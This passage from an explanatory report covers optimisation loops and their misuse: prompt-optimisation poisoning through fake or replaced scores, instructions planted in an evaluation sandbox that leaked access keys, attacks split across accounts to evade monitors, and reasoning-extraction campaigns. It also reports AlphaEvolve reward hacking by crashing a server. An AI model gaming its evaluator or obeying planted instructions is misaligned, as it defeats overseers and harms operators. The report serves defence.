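A separate model, trained on human preferences, rated every version. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers judged that the first revision removed most of the harm and that later ones made only small changes. In one example, the first revision of an answer about shoplifting already advised against theft and suggested food banks. The fourth critique was that discussing the law might be too intense for young children, though the request had not mentioned children.

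The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they revised without a critique. Bai and colleagues then trained new models on the revisions, so the full method involves more than a loop with fixed weights. They too describe their ideas as dual use, because making it easier to train a model to behave as its creators intend also helps creators with bad intentions.

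Later loops use a detector as the scorer. In *AEGIS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one model mark the offensive passages in a text and another rewrite them, for up to three rounds or until the result passed limits for toxicity and for closeness to the original. The toxicity score was 0.84 for rewrites without the marks, 0.35 with them, and 0.25 with the marks and further rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the loop, rated the removal of toxicity in these versions at 4.4, 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5. The further rounds improved both measures, but adding the marks lowered Gemini's rating, so the marks may have improved the toxicity score more than the text. In one Chinese example, the loop changed a claim that disabled people are a burden on society to a claim that they are part of it, which removed the insult by reversing the writer's meaning. Park and colleagues warn that a bad actor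 could invert the system to amplify harmful content.

The method also works for images. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) had a model check both the prompt and the generated image before rewriting the prompt. A model that checks only the prompt can miss an unsafe image or change a prompt that was already safe.

The most striking protective figures come from checks made while the model is still writing. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) pauses the model after every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. If the model gives "harmful" the higher probability, the program goes back to the last passage that passed and either continues from there or refuses. The method does not change the model's weights.

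On one benchmark of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 89.7% to 5.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without safety training, and from 44.4% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A single check was enough to lower the shares to 14.0% and 6.8%, respectively. The Qwen model's accuracy on school mathematics didn't fall, but each check takes extra time.

These results leave several gaps:

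- On another test set, 85% of harmful requests to the Qwen model still succeeded when the checks continued to the end of each reply. For the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, 46% did.
- The method catches only what the model itself recognises as harmful. A calm, well-written falsehood may pass.
- Phan and colleagues also tested eight published ways of getting round safeguards. All eight are older than the defence, so the results don't show what would happen with somebody who knew about it.
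- The checks belong to the software that runs the model. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave them out.

### Five questions for a reviewer

The possibility of reversal applies to nearly every loop, so it can't tell a reviewer which ones to worry about. These five questions can:

1. **Is there a cheap and valid score for the harm?** A valid score rises when the real harm rises. If the score is cheap but not valid, the loop produces false successes. If it is valid but expensive, the loop can't try much.

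2. **Will the proposer cooperate?** Many models refuse harmful requests, but how often depends on the request. Without extra protection, the instruction-following Llama model in Phan and colleagues' tests gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the requests in one set and 88.6% in another. Research that they review has found loops effective at getting models to produce content they would otherwise refuse.

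3. **How many scored attempts are available?** A rare failure becomes likely if someone can try often enough, as the calculation below shows.

4. **Does success on the score carry over to the world?** A message can persuade everyone in a test and still reach nobody, and a design can look good in a simulation although nobody can build it.

5. **What does the loop add to a single request?** If one plain request to the same model gives almost the same result, the reviewer should worry about the model more than the loop.

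For the third question, suppose each attempt gets past a safeguard with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 20 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not. If the safeguard blocks a request for the same reason every time, repeating it won't help. A proposer that learns from the scores may succeed sooner, even if the scores come without reasons. The agent in the poetry experiment worked out much of a hidden rubric from numbers alone.

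A clear "no" to any of the first four questions means that the loop gives limited help with that harm. The answers can differ within one loop, so the reviewer should take each kind of harm separately:

| Question | Abusive text | Misleading text | Physical harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and valid score? | Cheap and fairly valid | Cheap with simulated readers, more valid with real ones | Predictions are cheap, but a valid score needs experiments |
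| Will the proposer cooperate? | Depends on the model | Often, since persuasion can look like ordinary writing | Chatbots may refuse, but a specialised design program may have no way to |
| How many scored attempts? | Thousands | Thousands with simulated readers, far fewer with people | Few, if each needs an experiment |
| Does success carry over? | Largely, because the text itself does the harm | In part | Unknown until someone tests it |
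| What does the loop add? | Little, if the model is willing | A small to moderate gain in persuasion | More candidates, but no working product |

### Abusive and misleading text

Abuse is the easiest harm to score because ready-made classifiers exist for it. They are better at finding abuse than at grading it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, Park and colleagues' best English detector scored 78 for finding offensive passages and 68 when it also had to tell mild from severe ones. A reversed loop could therefore reach abusive text quickly, but later gains in its score might come from the classifier's mistakes.

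The loop also adds little if the model is willing to write an insult, because one request is enough. It matters more when the model refuses at first, or when someone wants abusive text that gets past a moderation filter. Getting past a filter involves two scores, one for abuse and one from the filter, and the filter's feedback is as useful to that person as the abuse score. Some loops can make text more abusive without scoring abuse, since tweets grew more toxic when models rewrote them only for engagement.

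Misleading text is harder to score, because the harm depends on what readers come to believe. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their persuasion scorer on 56,283 conversations between people and GPT-4o, or about 8,400 hours at the study's average of nine minutes each. Once such a scorer exists, each score takes only a model call. An organisation could build one, and a single person could then use a copy. A reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone has already published a scorer for the harm, as well as how hard it would be to make one.

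The same study is the best evidence on whether persuasion carries over. Its participants were real people, and a month later between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. But they were taking part in a paid survey, and the researchers measured their opinions, which can change without a change in their votes or other actions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered how much people trusted it but did not consistently change their decisions to give to charity. A loop that raised trust ratings might therefore have little effect on what people do.

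Compared with a single request, choosing the best reply added 2.3 points for open models, as the previous section described, but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. In a separate comparison across their experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. One sentence in a prompt can thus add about as much as a scorer built from thousands of hours of data. The study used the scorer for best-of-n selection, so a loop that also revised its messages might gain more.

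Selection did help a weak model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama small enough to run on a good laptop. It raised the model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of the much larger GPT-4o. For a reviewer this may be the more important result, because it means more people can produce persuasive text without relying on a company that could refuse to serve them.

### Physical harm

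For physical harm, the answer to the first question is usually the most reassuring. The drug-discovery software could score 40,000 molecules within hours because it only predicted their toxicity. A valid score would require someone to make each substance and test it. If a laboratory runs one experiment at a time and each takes a week, scoring 1,000 attempts takes about 19 years, while a text classifier could score the same number in minutes.

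The fourth question raises further obstacles, because even a correct prediction doesn't supply materials, equipment, practical skill or a way to avoid notice. A loop that works only with text and predictions can't test any of these. Loops connected to automated laboratories or other physical equipment need a separate review, because they can obtain real measurements.

This protection depends on predictions staying unreliable. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that models trained on biological data increasingly predict results that once required repeated laboratory work, including some with dangerous uses. As these predictions improve, a valid score becomes easier to obtain, and the answers to the first and third questions change. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a judgement made about last year's models. For loops in biology or chemistry, an expert in the field should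 judge how well the available predictions match experiments.

Model refusals are a weak barrier here. A general chatbot may refuse to help, but the molecule generator had no refusals to overcome. A reviewer should therefore look at every model and program the loop can call, not only the language model that writes the proposals.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Sceptics can argue that the loop changes little, because a capable person can already draft, test and revise text by hand. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written propaganda was as persuasive as propaganda written by people. If AI can only match human writers, it won't make a skilled propagandist more persuasive.

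A lack of candidate weapons may not be what limits physical harm. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. Someone who could make and use one could choose a known one, so a list of 40,000 candidates wouldn't remove the main obstacles.

Weak scorers also mislead attackers. A propagandist's loop can exploit simulated readers just as the essay loop exploited its judge, and the propagandist may then publish messages that score very well but persuade nobody. Most people with bad intentions will not run a held-out test or pay for human raters, so they may be easier to fool than a careful builder.

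A loop still lowers three barriers to producing harmful content. It requires less skill, because the person has to recognise success or choose a scorer for it, but doesn't have to know how to improve a draft. It also requires less time and patience. Someone who needs five minutes for each revision takes about 42 hours to make 500, while a loop that needs ten seconds takes under an hour and a half. Finally, it costs less. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, find that language models have already lowered the cost of fluent misinformation, which people can adapt to different languages and audiences within seconds.

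The point about weak scorers applies less to someone who sends messages online, because they can use real clicks and replies as the score, and these are harder to game than a simulated audience. Someone who sends a million messages also doesn't need each one to work, since a response rate of one in a thousand still produces a thousand responses.

Neither side has the comparison that would settle the matter, but present evidence favours the reply for text and the sceptics for physical harm. Text is easy to score, and the results with the small Llama model show that selection can partly make up for a weaker model. For physical harm, nobody has shown that a loop's high-scoring designs work, and the remaining steps still need people with skill and equipment.

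For text, that comparison would give novices and professionals the same task and the same budget. Some would revise by hand, and others would use a single request to a model, best-of-n or a loop. The topic could be harmless, such as a choice between two good charities, and the study should measure what real readers do, not what the scorer predicts. If novices with the loop match professionals working by hand, the loop replaces skill. If they do no better than novices with a single request, the sceptics are right about the loop, though the model might still be a concern.

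The readers would also have to receive messages over weeks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most studies use simplified, one-off situations, such as rating a single message. Such studies can't measure the effect of a persistent campaign, and persistence is one of the loop's main advantages.

To assess the risk of physical harm without handling dangerous substances, researchers can test the same kind of loop on a harmless property, such as how well a compound dissolves. They would make the loop's top-ranked candidates and some chosen by a specialist, then compare the measured results with the predictions. If most of the loop's candidates fail, a valid score still depends on experiments. If most succeed, the reviewer should treat predictions in similar areas as a usable score and look more closely at who can run the loop and what equipment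 it can access.

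## Protecting the loop and the services it uses

People who want to use a loop for harm may be able to interfere with one that somebody else runs for an ordinary purpose, instead of building their own. Whoever runs the loop has to prevent this, while the companies that provide language models have to notice when a customer is using many small requests to search for something harmful.

### Why feedback is a way in

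Suppose the shopkeeper now runs a loop that improves the prompt of a customer service chatbot. Each night, a scorer rates the chatbot's answers from that day, and the proposer rewrites the prompt to earn higher ratings. Customers write much of the text that the proposer reads, even though they can't edit the prompt itself.

The proposer uses scores and comments to rewrite the prompt, so anyone who can change them can steer its changes, and the rewritten prompt then affects every later customer. A false score is also hard to spot, since a nine from an intruder looks the same as one from the real scorer.

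Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, measured how much damage this can do. Their attacker cannot reach the model's weights or the optimiser's code, but can do one of three things:

- send harmful queries for the loop to learn from
- replace the real scores, for example by taking over an outside rating service
- put text that looks like a score inside a query, leaving the real scores alone

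TextGrad, the written-criticism method described earlier, improved a one-line prompt over 50 steps. GPT-4.1 was both the proposer and the chatbot, and a reward model scored the answers for helpfulness. The researchers measured what share of 300 held-out harmful requests the chatbot answered. They reported the highest share at any step, because a builder might stop there.

| What the attacker did | Share answered at the start | Highest share | Reported change, in points |
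|---|---|---|---|
| Sent harmful queries | 7% | 5% | -2 |
| Sent harmful queries, with correctness as the score | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Replaced the scores with ratings of harm | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| Replaced the scores, with GPT-5.1 as the model | 1% | 24% | +24 |
| Put fake scores in the queries | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Put fake scores in the queries, a tenth of them harmful | 8% | 18% | +10 |
| Put fake scores in the queries, with each query marked | 7% | 15% | +7 |

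Some changes differ by a point from the other columns because of rounding.

Harmful queries alone did not weaken the chatbot when the score was helpfulness. After the first batch, the proposer added instructions to refuse such requests. When the score was correctness, the same queries raised the share to 27%, so a scorer that ignores safety is a weakness even when nobody tampers with the scores.

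Replacing the scores did the most damage, and a newer model reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. Putting fake scores inside queries did less damage but is easier, because the attacker only has to send messages and see which ones get harmful replies.

The remedy for fake scores was to put markers around each query to show the proposer where the customer's text began and ended. This cut the rise from 23 points to 7. The average helpfulness score rose from 0.57 under attack to 0.61, the same as with no fake scores. The program adds the markers without reading the queries, so the method also suits companies that promise not to read their customers' messages.

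Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the highest of 50 measurements depends partly on luck, so the exact figures are uncertain. In most of the runs every training query was harmful, a far higher share than in normal traffic. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the markers and tried to imitate them.

### The operator's checklist

These five precautions cover the routes in the study and one that criminals have already used.

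1. Authenticate the scores. The scorer can sign each score with a secret key, together with the candidate's number and the round. The loop then rejects any score that is unsigned, repeated or meant for another candidate. A signature shows where a score came from, but a scorer that an intruder controls will sign false scores too. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent metrics and flagging large disagreements, though they did not test this.

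2. Separate data from instructions. Customer messages, web pages and the output of tools are all data, and any of them may contain text that looks like a score or a command. The program should mark where each piece begins and ends, after removing any copies of the markers from the text itself. Real scores should reach the proposer in a field that only the scorer can fill. Marking reduced the effect of fake scores but did not remove it, so the other precautions are still necessary.

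3. Log every candidate, with its score, the comments on it and the source of each. Later candidates build on earlier ones, so one false score can influence many rounds. With a complete log, the shopkeeper can find the first affected prompt, go back to the one before it and discard everything that followed. The log should be somewhere that candidates cannot write to.

4. Limit what candidates can do when they run. A candidate program should have no passwords, no access keys and no network connection unless its task requires them, and it should have a cap on time and spending. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated evaluation sandbox. The sandbox handed over the access keys it held, including the company's keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used these keys for further attacks, and tried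 similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its owner, who may also have to pay for it.

5. Rerun the safety tests on the final prompt or program before using it. Tests of the starting version say little about the final one, as the GPT-5.1 result shows. The tests should be held out from the loop, and the builder should set the pass mark before the run. Suppose the shopkeeper's chatbot answers 21 of 300 harmful test requests with the old prompt and 45 with the new one. The shopkeeper should keep the old prompt, even if customers rated the new one higher.

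A loop that learns from the public needs all five precautions, but the last two matter most for a small loop with a local test suite and no outside data.

### What a provider can see

A model provider sees the requests that a loop sends, but the scorer often runs somewhere else. Anthropic describes a group whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and kept modifying the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those products were the loop's scorer, and they belonged to other companies, so Anthropic could not have switched them off.

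Single requests may also look harmless. In another case, a company that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to write messages for over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the charges.

Providers therefore need to look at several requests together. The simplest way is to keep a record for each account, so that a suspicious series of revisions counts for more than any single revision. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that this depends on users having a stable identity, and that a determined person can change accounts. Changing accounts takes effort, however, and opening many of them can look unusual.

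Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares requests across accounts. As an example of the problem, they cite a campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers with about thirty targets split their work into small tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions. The monitor tries to do this while the requests are still arriving:

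1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system turns the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. If the request is suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together.
4. That model allows or refuses the new request.

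Only a few requests reach the third step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The researchers tested the monitor on harmful cybersecurity tasks, each split across accounts and hidden in ordinary traffic. They counted a task as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Ordinary conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Harmful tasks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
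|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped at both levels, but both monitors caught fewer tasks when there was more ordinary traffic. Harmful conversations are probably much rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, so comparing accounts may help less there.

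Six testers who knew fully how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt even when they changed accounts. A loop also produces related attempts, since each candidate is usually a revision of an earlier one. Brown and colleagues say their monitor does not solve the problem, and someone who works hard to disguise the pieces can still get some of them past it.

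### How much scoring detail to return

A refusal can also serve as a score. If a service returns a 71% probability that a request was harmful, along with the rule it broke, a proposer can use both to write the next attempt. Providers can reveal less by returning only a yes or a no, with the same general explanation each time.

They can also withhold parts of the model's output. Anthropic reports that one AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find ways to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign to copy Claude's abilities. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model.

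Hiding the details is not enough if attempts are unlimited, because even a rare failure then becomes likely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested an automated attacker that learned after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and whether the model had given a harmful answer. Over up to ten attempts, it did no better than an attacker that made independent first attempts. The test covered only one attacker and 100 requests, and the poetry agent described earlier made good use of scores alone. Still, the result suggests that limiting attempts can matter as much as limiting detail.

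Less detail also makes the service worse for honest users. A novelist whose scene triggers a refusal needs to know what to change. A provider can publish its rules in full and keep only the numerical scores and thresholds secret.

### Graded access

Even a monitor with access to all activity may be unable to distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic found researchers using Claude to redesign toxins, which can lead to painkillers as well as weapons. Its biology classifier allowed most of this work by design, because it is meant to stop novices from obtaining known mass-casualty weapons. The company concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such fields, and that advanced biological capabilities should be available only through programmes for trusted users.

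With graded access, anyone can use the ordinary service, but people who want the riskiest abilities have to show who they are and why they need them. Working for a respectable employer is not enough evidence. One person who used Claude in research on dangerous bird flu viruses worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, but had hidden their location and identity.

Graded access also leads some users to switch to weaker or competing models. The bird flu researcher worked only with Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block such requests. Another group used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and returned to Anthropic's service within days of being banned. These accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the access and chooses which cases to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

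### Who pays for the monitoring

A provider can compare requests only if it keeps them, at least for a while. Law firms and hospitals may have good reasons to buy a service that stores nothing, but Anthropic found that one platform used such a service to hide virus research. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some data retention. A provider could intrude less by quickly deleting requests that don't look suspicious and letting staff read only those the monitor has flagged.

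Honest safety testers are especially likely to be wrongly refused, because their requests closely resemble an attacker's. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor for cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests but 14.1% of harmless questions about security, such as how a past break-in worked. When the researchers chose thresholds for their own classifiers, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. This is reasonable for a service with few security specialists among its users, but those specialists get most of the wrongful refusals.

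People who revise repeatedly for ordinary reasons can look suspicious too. The shopkeeper's loop sends dozens of similar requests and studies each result, as a harmful search would. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines a test for whether several accounts are working together. The provider slows a suspected group at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. Honest teams with backup accounts also move their work, and one such team triggered the test 82% to 98% of the time. The slowdowns also harm any legitimate customers in the group, and the test takes about three months.

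Even a small error rate can also affect many conversations. A service that refuses 1.47% of a million ordinary conversations a day turns away 14,700. A flag should therefore usually lead to a closer look or an identity check before a ban, and users need a way to appeal.

Providers cannot monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs on private hardware, because that person can run the whole loop without sending a request to anyone. Monitoring can stop people from using the strongest hosted models in a harmful search, but it has no effect on a search that a downloadable model can already carry out.

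### A loop that helped to build a defence

Loops can also improve the monitors. Monitoring every request to a model with another language model may double the cost of the service. A *probe* is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request. The model has already computed these numbers, so the only extra cost is running the probe.

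Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Their existing design worked on short requests but missed most attacks inside very long ones, such as a harmful question placed among several code libraries. Training on long inputs fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive.

They gave the design to AlphaEvolve as a starting program. AlphaEvolve wrote and tested about 2,500 designs, which the evaluator scored on a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms. These are the results on test prompts that the researchers had kept separate:

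| Measure | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's design |
|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in short requests | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Missed attacks in very long requests | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks using known ways round safeguards | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks that a model had disguised as stories | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.1% |
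| False alarms on ordinary very long requests | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Overall error fell by about 28%, with the largest gain on long requests. That gain is slightly weaker evidence than the others, because the search's score included some long inputs. The new design was worse at catching known ways around safeguards, a skill the search did not score.

The loop did about as well as the researchers, whose best designs had errors of 2.50% and 2.64%. These differences were not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which processed each request in full, had an error of 2.04% but cost far more to run. Using one of the researchers' probes for the clear cases and Flash only for the uncertain ones gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

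During the search, AlphaEvolve appeared to close about half of the gap between the starting design and a perfect score, but the final tests showed a smaller improvement. Part of the early progress was luck, because the same design can score differently from one training run to the next. The researchers reduced the effect of luck by training each design several times before scoring it.

Besides strengthening the defence, AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for writing the attacks used to test it, and reward hacking appeared in that search. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success, so AlphaEvolve scored well by producing prompts so long that they crashed the server. The researchers changed the rule to count a missing reply as a failure. The search eventually raised the success rate of single test attacks from 20% to 26%.

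Kramár and colleagues found that such surprises were common. They advise short trial runs before a long one, as do the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their probes do little to stop attackers who adapt to evade them.
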